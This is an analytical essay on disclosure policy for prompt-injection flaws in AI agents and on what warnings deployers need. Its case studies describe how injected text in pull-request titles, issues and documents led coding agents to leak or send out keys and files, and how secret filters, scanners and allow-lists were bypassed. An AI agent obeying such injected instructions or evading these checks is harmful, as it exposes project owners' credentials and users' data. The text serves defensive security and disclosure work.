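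The developer can manage the first three difficulties by splitting the report, running the attack many times and submitting the tool call by hand. The wait is harder to manage, because if the two sides have agreed to publish "once it is fixed", the developer can truthfully say for years that work continues. It can also block only the exact wording the finder reported and declare the flaw fixed, which leaves deployers wrongly believing they are safe.

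### What should end the wait

In ordinary disclosure, the deadline gives the developer time to write a patch and a reason to hurry. When no patch is coming, delaying publication is useful only while someone is using the time to reduce the harm. The finder and the developer could agree to publish when containment measures are released, after a private warning to deployers, or on a fixed date.

The best reason to publish is that deployers can then contain the flaw. If the developer adds a setting that stops the assistant from emailing outsiders, deployers can turn it on the day they read the notice. But the developer decides when to build that setting, so if publication has to wait for it, a developer could avoid publishing by never building it.

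A private warning works when the developer knows its customers. The company that sells the email assistant can write to its customers' administrators a week before it publishes the flaw. Nobody has a list of users for a free tool that anyone can copy from GitHub, and a warning to thousands of firms will not stay private for long.

A fixed publication date does not depend on anyone's cooperation. Cline, for example, acted on Adnan Khan's private report only after Khan had made the flaw public. Publishing also carries a risk. In the rush to respond, Cline missed one credential, and an intruder used it.

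The most workable rule combines all three. On the day of the report, the finder sets the latest date for publication. Ninety days is reasonable, since Johann Rehberger gave vendors 90 or 120. The finder publishes sooner if containment is available and the known deployers have had a week's warning. The finder can extend the date once, by perhaps 30 days, for a specific containment measure with a release date. Hope that the next model will resist better does not justify an extension, and the deadline still applies if the vendor blocks the reported wording.

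Publishing in two stages also helps. The first stage is a notice of what is exposed and how deployers can limit the exposure. The second, about 30 days later, is a technical account of how the attack works. Deployers need the notice urgently, but few need the technical account to protect themselves.

### Comment and Control

A case that became public in April 2026 shows what happens without such a rule. It involved GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, called workflows, in response to events in a project, such as a stranger opening an issue. Many projects now have a workflow that passes the stranger's text to an AI agent. The agent often runs on a machine that also holds the project's secrets, such as access tokens and the API key to which model usage is billed.

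The security researcher Aonan Guan found that outsiders could make these agents publish the secrets. *Comment And Control* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on three products. Guan found the last two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, and others.

Claude Code Security Review, from Anthropic, checks proposed code changes for security flaws. It pasted the title of each pull request straight into the prompt, placed no limits on the agent's tools, and let the agent's commands inherit the secrets. Guan put instructions in a title, and the agent posted an Anthropic key and a GitHub token in its review. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that an attacker could then change the title back to an innocent one and delete the agent's message.

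Google's Gemini CLI Action answers issues. The researchers added a passage made to look like a trusted part of the prompt, and the agent published its own key in a public comment.

GitHub protected its Copilot agent better, by removing secrets from the environment in which the agent's commands ran, scanning its changes for credentials, and restricting its network access to an allow-list. Guan got past all three protections. The agent could still run a command that read the secrets from other programs on the same machine, and simple encoding hid them from the scanner. The agent then sent them out in an ordinary code change to GitHub, which was on the allow-list. Someone on the project first had to assign the malicious issue to Copilot, but that person would not see the instructions, which were in a hidden comment.

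Only some projects with such an agent were at risk. VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* points out that GitHub by default withholds secrets from workflows triggered by an outsider's pull request. However, many projects with AI agents use a different trigger that gives the workflow access to secrets.

All three companies paid. The dates below come from BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*, and the last row gives the number of days until Guan's post on 15 April 2026.

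| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 17 October 2025 | 29 October 2025 | 8 February 2026 |
| Bounty | $100 on 25 November | $1,337 on 20 January | $500 on 4 March |
| Days from report to publication | 180 | 168 | 66 |

Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 but told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked the command Guan had used to list running programs and changed the documentation to say that projects should use the tool only on trusted pull requests. Guan replied that another common command exposes the same data. Google added warnings to the agent's standing instructions but left its tools unchanged, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

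GitHub first closed the report, saying that it could not reproduce the attack and that the problem was a known issue, as it had said of the malware report about Copilot's command-line version. Guan then sent GitHub the company's own filtering code, extracted from the product, to show that the designers had meant to keep these secrets from the agent. GitHub reopened the report and paid, but called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation" that it was still exploring ways to restrict. BestHub records a fix on the day of the payment, but neither account explains what the fix changed.

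When Guan published, none of the three companies had issued a CVE or an advisory, and none answered Lyons's questions. Guan knew that some projects had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version and warned that "those users may never know they are vulnerable". The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* adds that vulnerability scanners do not flag a flaw that has no CVE.

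Anthropic fairly points out that it built the tool for trusted input, and a project that opens it to strangers takes on some of the risk. But projects that installed the tool before the documentation changed had no reason to reread the documentation, and an advisory would have reached at least some of them. The case for a CVE is weaker for Copilot's agent because it runs on GitHub's own machines, where any fix reaches everyone at once. Copilot's customers still needed a notice, because they had to search old issues for hidden instructions and decide whether to replace their credentials.

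### Which flaws have received CVEs

A vendor can obtain a CVE without having a patch. VentureBeat wrote in April that no coding-agent injection had yet received one. That was wrong, since Rehberger's Copilot and Claude Code flaws had both had CVEs since August 2025. More followed within months of Guan's post:

| Flaw | Repair | Public notice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI trusts files that strangers submit and ignores part of its command list | Asks for explicit trust and enforces the list | Advisory on 24 April 2026; CVE-2026-12537 on 24 June |
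| Claude Code Action takes tool settings from a stranger's pull request | Takes them from the project's own branch | Advisory on 10 June; CVE-2026-47751 on 16 July |
| Claude Code pre-approves a site where anyone can publish | Repaired in version 2.1.163 | CVE-2026-54316 on 23 June |
| Claude Code Action can read secrets from outside its sandbox | Refuses to open the files that hold them | Microsoft's post on 5 June, which names no CVE |
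| Programs can bypass Claude Code's network sandbox | Repaired in version 2.1.88 | No CVE and no release note |

Google's advisory came nine days after Guan's post but covers two other bugs. GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) credits researchers from two security companies, Novee and Pillar, and does not mention Guan. In automated jobs, Gemini CLI loaded settings from whatever folder it was working in, even one that a stranger had submitted. In a mode that skips confirmations, it also ignored the detailed restrictions in its list of permitted commands, so a project that allowed one harmless command in effect allowed any. Google says an attacker could use the second bug to run code through prompt injection. The advisory lists the fixed versions and tells users to review their workflows, because the update alone does not make a workflow safe for untrusted input.

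The CVE followed two months later. The description in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers only the malicious settings file. A deployer would have to follow the link to Google's advisory to learn about the prompt injection.

Anthropic's records follow a similar pattern. GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code Action* (2026) attributes that flaw to the way the action loaded its settings. MITRE's record of CVE-2026-54316 attributes its flaw to the pre-approved site and mentions untrusted content only as something an attacker needs. In each case the vendor could name the faulty software and a version that fixes it. None of these CVEs covers the model's tendency to obey injected instructions, which fits the scheme of one record for the class and one for each instance.

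However, even a flaw with a clear fix may not get a notice. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code Action confined the agent's commands to a sandbox but let its file-reading tool run outside it, where it could read a file containing the project's Anthropic key. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, Anthropic fixed it six days later in version 2.1.128, and Microsoft waited another month before publishing. The disclosure process was quick and orderly, but Microsoft's account lists no CVE for deployers to search for.

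Guan also found a bypass of Claude Code's network sandbox that an attacker could have combined with an injection to send data out, SecurityWeek reports in *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the bug before Guan's report. ThaiCERT says in *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* that the fix was visible in a public code repository but missing from the release notes. Few deployers read a supplier's code changes, and attackers looking for unpatched copies have much more reason to read them.

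The lack of a patch for prompt injection therefore only partly explains the silence. A vendor that changes its software to stop a reported theft should request a CVE for that change, even if it is only a partial fix. Anthropic could have done so when it blocked Guan's command in November, as long as it noted in the record that other commands might still work.

Records should also state whether anyone has exploited the flaw, which can be hard to tell from public accounts. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports that Anthropic knew of attacks on some variants of a flaw before it became public, and gives a severity score of 7.8. A separate eSecurity Planet article, on research presented in August, links Anthropic's response to CVE-2026-54316. But MITRE's record scores that flaw at 6.0, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked it as not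 exploited on the day of publication. The attacks may have used a different flaw, but a deployer could not tell which one from these accounts.

### Should finders share injections like malware?

In April 2025, a year before Guan's post, the security researcher Michael Bargury argued in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that most injections should not be routinely reported in private. He argued that blocking one prompt protects users only very briefly, because someone will find another, often on the same day, and that announcing the flaw is "fixed" makes defenders less careful. In his view, designers accept more risk when they give an agent more power, and organisations cannot judge that trade-off unless they see vivid examples of what goes wrong.

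Bargury would treat prompt injections like malware. Any general-purpose computer can run a malicious program, so researchers do not report each new one privately to Microsoft or Apple. They share it as soon as possible, and nobody thinks that blocklisting one sample repairs the operating system. Bargury would reserve private disclosure for flaws in an agent's architecture, where the vendor may have taken a risk by mistake and can correct it.

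The comparison is weakest on what finders would share. As Bargury notes, malware researchers mostly publish a sample's hash, a short fingerprint that lets a defender recognise the file but does not let anyone run it. A hash of an injection would be nearly useless, because changing one word changes the hash. To help defenders, the finder would have to publish the text, which an attacker could paste into an email, or a close description of it. Malware samples also usually come from attacks that have already happened, while a finder's injection may be new to everyone.

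Another reason to report privately is that deployers respond slowly. Antivirus companies can send new signatures to millions of machines within hours, but no similar system reaches the projects that run AI agents. Somebody at each project has to notice the problem and edit a workflow, and a published attack works against the project until they do.

Finally, many injection attacks rely partly on something the vendor can fix, and the finder may not know this in advance. Rehberger's Copilot attack depended on the agent's permission to edit its own settings. If Rehberger had posted the prompt as another example of an unsolved problem, attackers would have learned about the settings file at the same time as Microsoft.

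Comment and Control supports much of what Bargury predicted. Anthropic blocked only one of several commands that would work for the attack, and Google added instructions for the model to follow. Private reporting gave the companies time to make these small changes, while projects kept running the agents for months without a warning. Those projects most needed to know that the agent read strangers' text on a machine that held secrets, and that its tools could reach those secrets. Guan could have published this description of the architecture in October 2025 without including any attack text.

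But it also shows why Guan was right to report first. Every product had repairable software bugs, including an unrestricted command tool and a filter that covered only some of the programs on the machine. Anyone with a GitHub account could have attacked Anthropic's and Google's tools without the victim doing anything. As Microsoft notes, a public project's workflow files are public too, so an attacker could search them for suitable targets. GitHub took the Copilot flaw seriously only after Guan had argued the point with technical evidence, which would have been harder while attackers were already copying the method.

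The disagreement is smaller than the title of Bargury's essay suggests, because Bargury would also have disclosed the architectural faults in these products privately. The remaining questions are when to warn deployers and what to do with the attack text. A finder should report a new attack on a named product privately, but should not let the vendor delay a general warning beyond the outside date. The malware model fits well if attackers are already using an injection, because they have the text and sharing samples mainly helps defenders.

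Withholding the attack text has limited value against skilled attackers, who can write their own once they know where the weakness is, but it does more to stop people who would only copy and paste. Guan's April post showed the attacks in enough detail to copy, which let projects test themselves. A harmless version that makes the agent print a fixed word would have worked just as well for most projects' tests.

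### One flaw in many products

Guan's reports also show a problem with the timing of disclosure. All three attacks follow one pattern, so publishing the Anthropic case alone would have pointed attackers towards Google and GitHub. But waiting for GitHub, which received its report almost four months after Anthropic, kept Anthropic's users uninformed for longer. A finder who suspects that a flaw affects several products would do better to tell all the likely vendors in the same week and give them the same final date for publication. If the finder later learns that another vendor is affected, they can withhold the details of that vendor's product without delaying the general warning.

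Even a finder with plenty of time may get little response. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, built a program that traces text from an outsider through a workflow. It reports a flaw if the text reaches the prompt of an agent that can act, or if a model's answer to the text controls a later command. They ran it on 13,392 workflows, and it flagged 519. They confirmed by hand that 496 were exploitable. Of these, 343 were new, and other people had already reported the remaining 153, which were still unrepaired.

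Wang and colleagues gave priority to 187 of the new cases, in projects that had attracted some public interest or had run a workflow successfully. Here is what happened to them:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Prioritised for disclosure | 187 |
| No private channel for a report | 102 |
| Formally reported | 85 |
| Maintainers replied | 26 |
| Accepted or fixed | 24 |

Where a project had no private channel, the researchers asked its maintainers to open one, without giving technical details. Of the 24 successes, the maintainers had fixed 21 and accepted three. The other two replies, about OpenAI and Google workflows, acknowledged the reports. Two of the flaws had CVEs, and seven more were awaiting them.

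The maintainers who replied nearly always did something useful, so private reports can lead to repairs even though prompt injection as a class has no fix. But there were only 26 replies, so more than two thirds of the 85 formal reports went unanswered. A finder who waits for every maintainer to agree might never publish. Wang and colleagues instead described the general pattern, named the projects that had replied, and gave only totals for the rest.

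For flaws like these, a finder can protect more people by reporting to whoever maintains the shared component. An action is a reusable building block for workflows, and 393 of the 496 exploitable workflows used the same one, ai-inference. Seven of the 26 replies concerned files named summary.yml, which suggests that the projects had copied a common template. Among workflows where an outsider's text could have reached something dangerous, restrictions built into actions protected 335, while restrictions added by the workflow's author protected only 56. Only 21 of 1,033 actions offered a way to restrict who could trigger them. Google's official example workflow also had the flaw until Google fixed it after the researchers' report.

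Fixing a template does not fix the projects that have already copied it, so some individual reports remain necessary. The dispute over Anthropic's Model Context Protocol shows the opposite failure, in which only the individual products get fixed. The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) reports ten CVEs for separate tools, while the shared design did not change. It quotes Anthropic telling the finders that this design "does not represent a secure default". If that is the maintainer's view, the finder and the maintainer should publish it in a notice about the design, so that developers see it before building new products.

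### Sending one report to many vendors

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out to make it easier to report one flaw to several organisations. They compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used different categories for the same problems. Only three systems let a finder stay anonymous. Eight coordinated with other organisations in some way, but recipients did not pass reports on by default, so a finder whose flaw affected five developers had to fill in five forms.

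FLARE-AI, a system for reporting flaws, first asks what kind of flaw the finder has and then shows only the relevant questions. Six fields are compulsory. The system produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format. The finder can download it and handle the disclosure themselves, or have the system send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the model-hosting site Hugging Face helped develop it, as did MITRE and the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates disclosures between vendors.

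The most useful part of a prompt-injection report may be the detail about the affected system. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and which product the finder used to reach it, but most forms have a field only for the model's name. Since an injection usually depends on the tools around the model, a report that identifies the system only as "Claude" or "Gemini" may be impossible to check.

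FLARE-AI does not specify when recipients should publish. Each extra recipient may leak the report or release a visible repair before the others do. The finder should therefore state the latest publication date in the report, and can ask a coordinator such as CERT to hold the vendors to it. The finder should send the attack text only to vendors that need it to reproduce the flaw. An incident database can record the flaw without the attack text.

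### Open-weight models

A developer that hosts its own model can quickly replace a weak version for every customer, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Old copies stay on private machines, inside products, and in models that other people have trained from the original. The developer cannot recall these copies, and nobody has a complete list of them.

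A warning therefore has to reach more people and stay visible for longer. It should state exactly which files are affected and whether the finder has tested any models derived from them. A site such as Hugging Face can show the warning on the model's page and on the pages of known derivatives, though it cannot reach copies already downloaded. The finder should also tell the developers of popular programs that run the model, because they can add containment in an ordinary update. If the fault is in the code that assembles the prompt or strips forged markers from it, the developers can fix it and issue a CVE in the normal way.

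Keeping the general weakness secret achieves little here. An attacker who has the weights can practise as often as they like without being detected, and can use methods that need access to the model's internal calculations. Waiting for the next version is also less useful than usual, since many deployers will never install it. Someone who finds such a flaw therefore has good reason to publish a warning soon after the developer confirms it.

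Attack text that works against a hosted model may stop working after the next update, so publishing it later does less harm. Text that works against an open-weight model will keep working against every unmodified copy. The finder should leave that text out of both the first notice and the technical account, and share it only with people who test or repair systems built on the model.

### What to publish and when

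The decision depends mainly on whether ordinary software can contain the harm while the feature keeps working, and whether anyone other than the finder is using the attack on real systems. Ordinary software can stop the email assistant from sending a contract to a stranger, for example, but it cannot stop an email from slanting the assistant's summary of it.

By these tests, projects should have heard about the Claude Code Security Review flaw by 25 November 2025. Anthropic had finished its change by then, and projects could already limit the harm by requiring a maintainer's approval before the agent ran on an outsider's pull request. Guan's post came 141 days later. Microsoft has since reported real injection attempts against several vendors' AI workflows, so anyone who finds a similar flaw today should check for attacks before agreeing to delay disclosure.

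The periods below are starting points. A finder might shorten them when an attack is easy to guess, or use the single extension when a specific containment measure is nearly ready. For open-weight models, the limits on attack text apply permanently.

| Can software contain the harm? | Are attacks under way? | When to publish | What to publish | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | When containment is available and known deployers have had a week's warning, or 90 days after the report if that comes first | A notice with the affected versions and the containment steps; a technical account 30 days later | Working attack text, unless deployers cannot test their systems without it |
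| Yes | Yes | Within two days of confirming the attacks, even if deployers must apply the containment by hand | The containment steps, the signs of an attack and the credentials to replace; samples of the real attacks for defenders | Attack text that is not yet in circulation, and the technical account for 30 days |
| No | No | Within 30 days of confirming the flaw, because no containment is coming | The possible harm, the features that expose deployers to it, and how to switch them off or check their results | Working attack text and the steps for building it |
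| No | Yes | The same day | Advice to switch off the affected feature, with the signs of an attack; samples for defenders | Any detail that deployers do not need to recognise the attack |

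## What deployers should be told

A developer can warn deployers about a particular attack only after somebody has found it. The hypothetical firm makes its most important decisions about the email assistant before then, when it buys the product and sets it up. It decides whether to use the assistant at all, which data and tools to connect, and which defences to add. A notice is adequate if it gives an administrator enough information to make those decisions.

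### What the notice has to contain

An administrator deciding what to connect to the assistant needs to know that it may follow instructions in the mail it reads, and that no known change removes this weakness. Someone who expects a patch might connect the customer files now, thinking the risk will last only a few months.

The notice must also name the unsafe configurations, which are combinations of permissions that let one email do serious harm. General advice to be careful with sensitive data is too vague. The administrator needs to know that file search becomes far more dangerous once the assistant can also write to outsiders.

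Sometimes only the developer knows enough to identify an unsafe configuration. VentureBeat reports that in January 2026, researchers at PromptArmor attacked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, days after its launch. In their attack, the user has connected a folder of confidential files, and the attacker has placed a document with hidden instructions in it. Claude then sends files out through Anthropic's own API, because the sandbox allows traffic to that address. A deployer who knew only that the sandbox restricted outgoing traffic would probably have thought the folder was safe. The notice should therefore list the destinations the sandbox still allows.

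The firm needs to know which protections are on by default, and on which platforms, to decide which defences to add. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic's low browser rates for Claude Opus 4.8 came from its own products with all safeguards on, and that API customers do not get those safeguards. If the email assistant's developer builds on that API, those rates do not apply to the assistant. The notice should also state what the developer leaves to the deployer and name the settings involved.

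To decide whether to use the assistant, the firm can compare the attack success rate with the firm's own break-even rate, which was 1.1% without containment and 33% with it. The firm needs an attack success rate for each type of use it is considering, for one attempt and for many, measured with the protections it will have. The notice should also give the product version and the other test details that any reported success rate needs.

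These facts can change, so the notice should state in advance what will make the developer revise it. Similarly, Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by its own models lists conditions under which the report's conclusions would no longer hold, such as a score above 60% on a test of evading monitors. For the email assistant, reasons to revise the notice could include a new model, a change in the default settings, or a test result well above the published rate.

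### What the four companies publish

In 2026, after Anthropic released Opus 4.8, VentureBeat compared what four companies had published about prompt injection and found that no two had measured the same thing. Anthropic gave attack success rates for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI gave a single score for resistance to known attacks through connectors, which link its models to other applications. Google claimed better resistance for Gemini 3 but put no figure in the model card. For Meta, VentureBeat found only tests of the protective software around its open Llama models.

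Some of those findings are now out of date. The table shows what later documents from each company offer a deployer.

| Document | Rates it gives | Protections during the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, card for Claude Opus 5, July | Separate rates for coding, computer use and browsing, by attempt and by scenario | Tests with and without protections |
| OpenAI, card for GPT-6 Astra, September | One combined rate for coding, computer use and tool use, within 1, 10 and 15 attempts; separate email tests for one product | Safeguards on in the combined test |
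| Google, research paper on Gemini 4 Argon and other models, November | Share of scenarios in which the model resisted up to 320 queries | None outside the Gemini models |
| Meta, report on Muse Spark 1.1, July | Rates on several benchmarks | None outside the model |

Anthropic's card is still the most detailed, but it omits a result that matters to ordinary customers. Cowork always scans incoming text for injections, and customers can add auto mode's check on the agent's actions. For the browser test, Anthropic reports results with neither protection and with both, but not with scanning alone, which is what customers have when auto mode is off. According to the card, Anthropic was also still setting up the contest in which outsiders attack the new model directly, so early customers had to decide without those results.

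OpenAI now publishes much more than it did in the spring. It added injection results to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August, according to TechRepublic. Anthropic had included the model in a comparison dated 24 July, so it had been publicly available for at least ten days before OpenAI added the results. In the September card, OpenAI dropped the connectors test because recent models had nearly perfect scores on it.

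The September card also has an appendix on dots, always-on agents that handle email among other work. OpenAI sent them 16,600 attack emails, mixed with about twice as many harmless ones, and none of the attacks succeeded. An automated attacker that kept refining its emails also failed in all 2,638 attempts. Human testers did find weaknesses, and OpenAI changed the rules on when a dot must ask its user for confirmation. It judged the remaining "known vulnerabilities" acceptable for release, partly because attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either "highly permissive prompts" or advanced techniques. If the card explained which prompts were too permissive, deployers could avoid them.

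VentureBeat's comparison did not cover Muse Spark, Meta's closed model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* discusses prompt injection in the first version, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives rates for a later one. In the second report, Meta explains that it tested the model without system-level defences and recommends that deployers add strict lists of permitted tools, isolated workspaces and safeguards suited to their application. The figures are already dated, because Meta released a newer version on 2 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

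Google's information is spread across several places. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* explains Google's testing methods, a separate research paper reports the Gemini 4 Argon results, and help pages and cloud documentation describe the protections. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page shows that Google updated the Gemini 4 Argon card on 13 October but not what changed. A deployer has to find these documents and work out which apply to the product it is buying.

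Even when every company publishes its attack success rates, the choice of test can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection on the three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Luna was the hardest to attack, at 2.94%, and Sol the easiest, at 3.77%, a small margin. Anthropic reports the opposite order on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol and 43.9% against Luna. A developer that built the email assistant on Luna could quote only OpenAI's result and still be truthful. The notice should therefore describe the test well enough for the firm to judge how closely it resembles the assistant's work.

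### OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Codex. It said that some features that use the network carry risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. In Codex, the label appears on the settings screen where a developer can give the agent internet access, with an explanation of what the setting changes, what risks it may bring and when it is appropriate. The same screen has Codex's allow-list settings.

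This is a good place for a warning because the reader is about to make the decision and can reduce the risk immediately. But the label looks the same whether Codex can reach one documentation site or the whole web, so a deployer cannot tell from it how much an allow-list would help.

OpenAI says it will remove a label once it determines that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use", but it does not name a test, a success rate or an outside judge. If a label disappears, a deployer cannot tell whether attacks have become harder or OpenAI has become more willing to accept the risk. Even a feature that is safe enough for general use may be too risky for a firm with confidential customer files.

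A measurable condition would be better. OpenAI could promise to keep the label until outside attackers, free to adapt their methods, had stayed below a stated success rate against the feature's default settings for several months. It should also announce each removal and publish the results behind it, since some deployers will have kept the feature off because of the label.

### Warnings that exist only in documentation

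Documentation suits long explanations and test methods, but people who do not look for a warning will not see it if it appears only there. This probably happened with Anthropic's warning in the Comment and Control case.

OpenAI's help page for Lockdown Mode usefully lists what the mode leaves exposed and sorts app permissions by risk for administrators. OpenAI advises against any use of untrusted apps, and rates reading from a trusted app as a medium risk because the app can supply the data that an attacker wants to steal. But a user can switch on Lockdown Mode without opening this page, and might wrongly assume that the mode covers Codex. The page shows when it was last updated but has no list of changes, so an administrator who read it a month ago would have to compare the two versions line by line to find what changed.

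A developer can check where its warnings appear by setting up the product as a new customer would. If a tester can connect private files and allow the product to send data outside without seeing the warning, the warning is in the wrong place. A short version belongs next to the setting, with a link to the details. One should also appear on the sales page and in the contract, because the person who approves the purchase may never open the settings.

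Some products warn users later, during use. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* describes warnings that appear when Gemini finds suspicious content or leaves it out of an answer. These warnings can help users decide whether to trust the answer, but they appear only when Gemini has detected something, and they come too late to help the administrator decide which data to connect.

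### Standing notice and event notice

Before they buy the product, deployers should get a standing notice that describes the risk that is always present, and they should be able to see it in the product afterwards. They should also get an event notice when the risk changes, either because attackers have a new technique or because the developer has altered the defences. The event notice should state who is affected, what has changed, what deployers should do and by when, and which records may show signs of an attack.

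A firm that gets a message about every reworded attack will soon stop reading the messages. The developer should send an event notice only when deployers need to act or when a fact in the standing notice is no longer true. This includes improvements, since a firm may want to turn a feature back on once the developer has made it safer.

Changes to hosted products are easy to miss because customers do not install anything. According to Gavish, Google manages some of Workspace's defences centrally, including user confirmations and rules on combining tools, and can change them through simple configuration updates. This lets Google react quickly to an attack, but it could also weaken a protection in the same way without the customer noticing. Models can also change while keeping the same name. In its September card, OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than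 the ones it tested at launch. A firm may therefore be running a different system from the one it assessed, even if it has changed nothing itself.

Users hit by an attack still need an event notice after it has been blocked centrally, so that they can check what data left their accounts. OpenAI has described rapid response systems that block attack campaigns as it becomes aware of them. Willison welcomed this but pointed out that a new attack would still be bad news for users caught before the block.

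The September card opens with a dated list of changes, a practice other developers should copy. One entry records that OpenAI corrected some health scores after finding a mistake in how it had set up the test. But deployers see the list only if they return to the page, so it cannot replace a message sent to them.

Users of old versions need a notice that remains useful even if the developer can no longer reach them. Installed software can check for new notices each time it starts and show them to the administrator, even if the administrator has declined the latest update. But some copies never connect to the developer, and some automated jobs run for years without anyone checking their output. The standing notice in each version should therefore carry an expiry date, after which the administrator has to look for a newer one. The developer should also keep the notices for old versions online,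 because the newest success rates do not apply to those versions. If the flaw can be repaired, the developer should request a CVE.

The developer may not know which firms bought the assistant from a reseller or through a cloud platform. It can require these intermediaries by contract to give buyers the standing notice before the sale and to forward event notices within one working day. It should also publish every notice in a public feed that any deployer can subscribe to, in case an intermediary fails to forward one. A message on the assistant's own administration page reaches these firms no matter who sold them the product.

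The intermediary also has to explain which protections apply on its platform. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* lists Model Armor, a service that protects against prompt injection, separately from the model's default filters. A company that sells a product built on Google's models should therefore tell buyers whether it has turned Model Armor on. The email assistant's developer is also an intermediary if it uses another company's model. When that company announces a change, the developer has to work out how the change affects the assistant and tell the firm, which may not know which model the assistant uses.

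### Objections to warning deployers

A frank notice need not give attackers much help. The general weakness has been public since 2022, and the notice can leave out attack text. Success rates do show which features are weakest, but an attacker can find that out by buying the product and practising on it. Many deployers lack the staff to run comparable tests, so withholding the rates would hurt them more than attackers.

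The fear is more reasonable when it is about a specific route that is still open, such as an allow-listed address where an attacker could collect stolen files. The developer should treat that route as a newly reported flaw, with the same limits on how long it can delay publication. OpenAI already separates its material in a similar way, with a public card that summarises an internal report on safeguards and omits details that might help attackers.

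People ignore warnings, and the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But those testers were working through a series of requests, whereas an administrator configures the assistant once for the whole firm and usually has time to read. The developer can test the notice by giving it to a dozen administrators and checking how each sets up a trial account. If most leave the dangerous combination on, the developer needs to rewrite the notice or redesign the settings. Whatever the result, the safe configuration should be the default, so that administrators who don't read the notice still get it.

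Warnings that ask ordinary users to spot attacks are much harder to justify. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing what the attacker wants. An email that uses these tactics may look like normal business. VentureBeat reports that Willison, after reviewing Cowork, wrote that it was not fair to tell non-programmers to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

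A third objection is that warnings shift the blame to the deployer. A developer could publish a long list of risks and then treat every theft as the customer's fault. This is a real danger, but without the warnings the deployer would suffer the same loss from a theft and have less chance of preventing it.

The notice can limit the blame-shifting by stating what each side controls. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, assigns developers the ongoing work of defending their models against prompt injection and points deployers to established infrastructure controls. Meta's advice to its API customers fits this division because they choose the tools and the workspace. It is fair to hold a deployer responsible for a setting if the notice explained the danger and the deployer could have changed it without losing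 the product's main use.

Whatever the law adds, a warning does not excuse any of these failures by the developer:

- It left a bug in the product that it could have repaired.
- It made an unsafe configuration the default.
- It gave advice that customers cannot follow. An email assistant that is safe only with trusted mail is of little use to a firm that gets 50,000 outside emails a day.
- It kept quoting a success rate after learning that the rate was too low.
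- It knew of an attack on its customers and did not tell them.

### A sample notice for the email assistant

The table compares a vague notice with a fuller one that would fit on a page. The product details and test results are invented. The last column shows what the firm gains from the fuller notice.

| Subject | Vague notice | Adequate notice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness | AI can make mistakes. Please check important information. | Version 4.2, 1 December 2026. The assistant may follow instructions in an email as if you had written them. This is prompt injection. We can block particular attacks, but no known change removes the weakness. | The firm knows not to wait for a patch. |
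| Unsafe settings | Take care when connecting sensitive data. | Do not let the assistant read outside mail, search private files and send mail to outsiders in the same session. One email could make it send out your files. Do not let it change payment details. | The administrator can recognise the dangerous combination. |
| Success rates | This is our most secure version yet. | In October 2026, outside testers adapted their attacks to version 4.2 with mail scanning on. They ran 100 scenarios for each use. **Misleading summary:** 6% of single attempts succeeded, and 41 scenarios failed within 50 attempts. **Private file sent out, with outside sending on:** 2% of single attempts succeeded, and 19 scenarios failed within 50 attempts. | The firm can compare the rate for each use with its break-even rate. |
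| Protections | Several layers of advanced security protect your data. | On our own service, mail scanning is on, and outside sending is off until you turn it on. If you bought the assistant through a cloud marketplace, outside sending is off but you have no mail scanning. Our API has neither protection. | Marketplace and API customers know what they have to add. |
| What to do | You are responsible for using the assistant appropriately. | Keep outside sending off, or restrict which files the assistant can send and approve each outside message. If you need only summaries, give the assistant read-only access to mail and no file search. Confirm new bank details by phone. Register a security contact with us, even if you bought from a reseller. | The firm has specific steps that it can carry out and check. |
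| Updates | We continually improve our protections. | We will write to your security contact before we change the model or a default setting. We will also write within two days if we confirm attacks that get past our protections, or if a test exceeds the rates above. After 1 March 2027, look for a newer notice. | The firm knows when to repeat its own assessment. |

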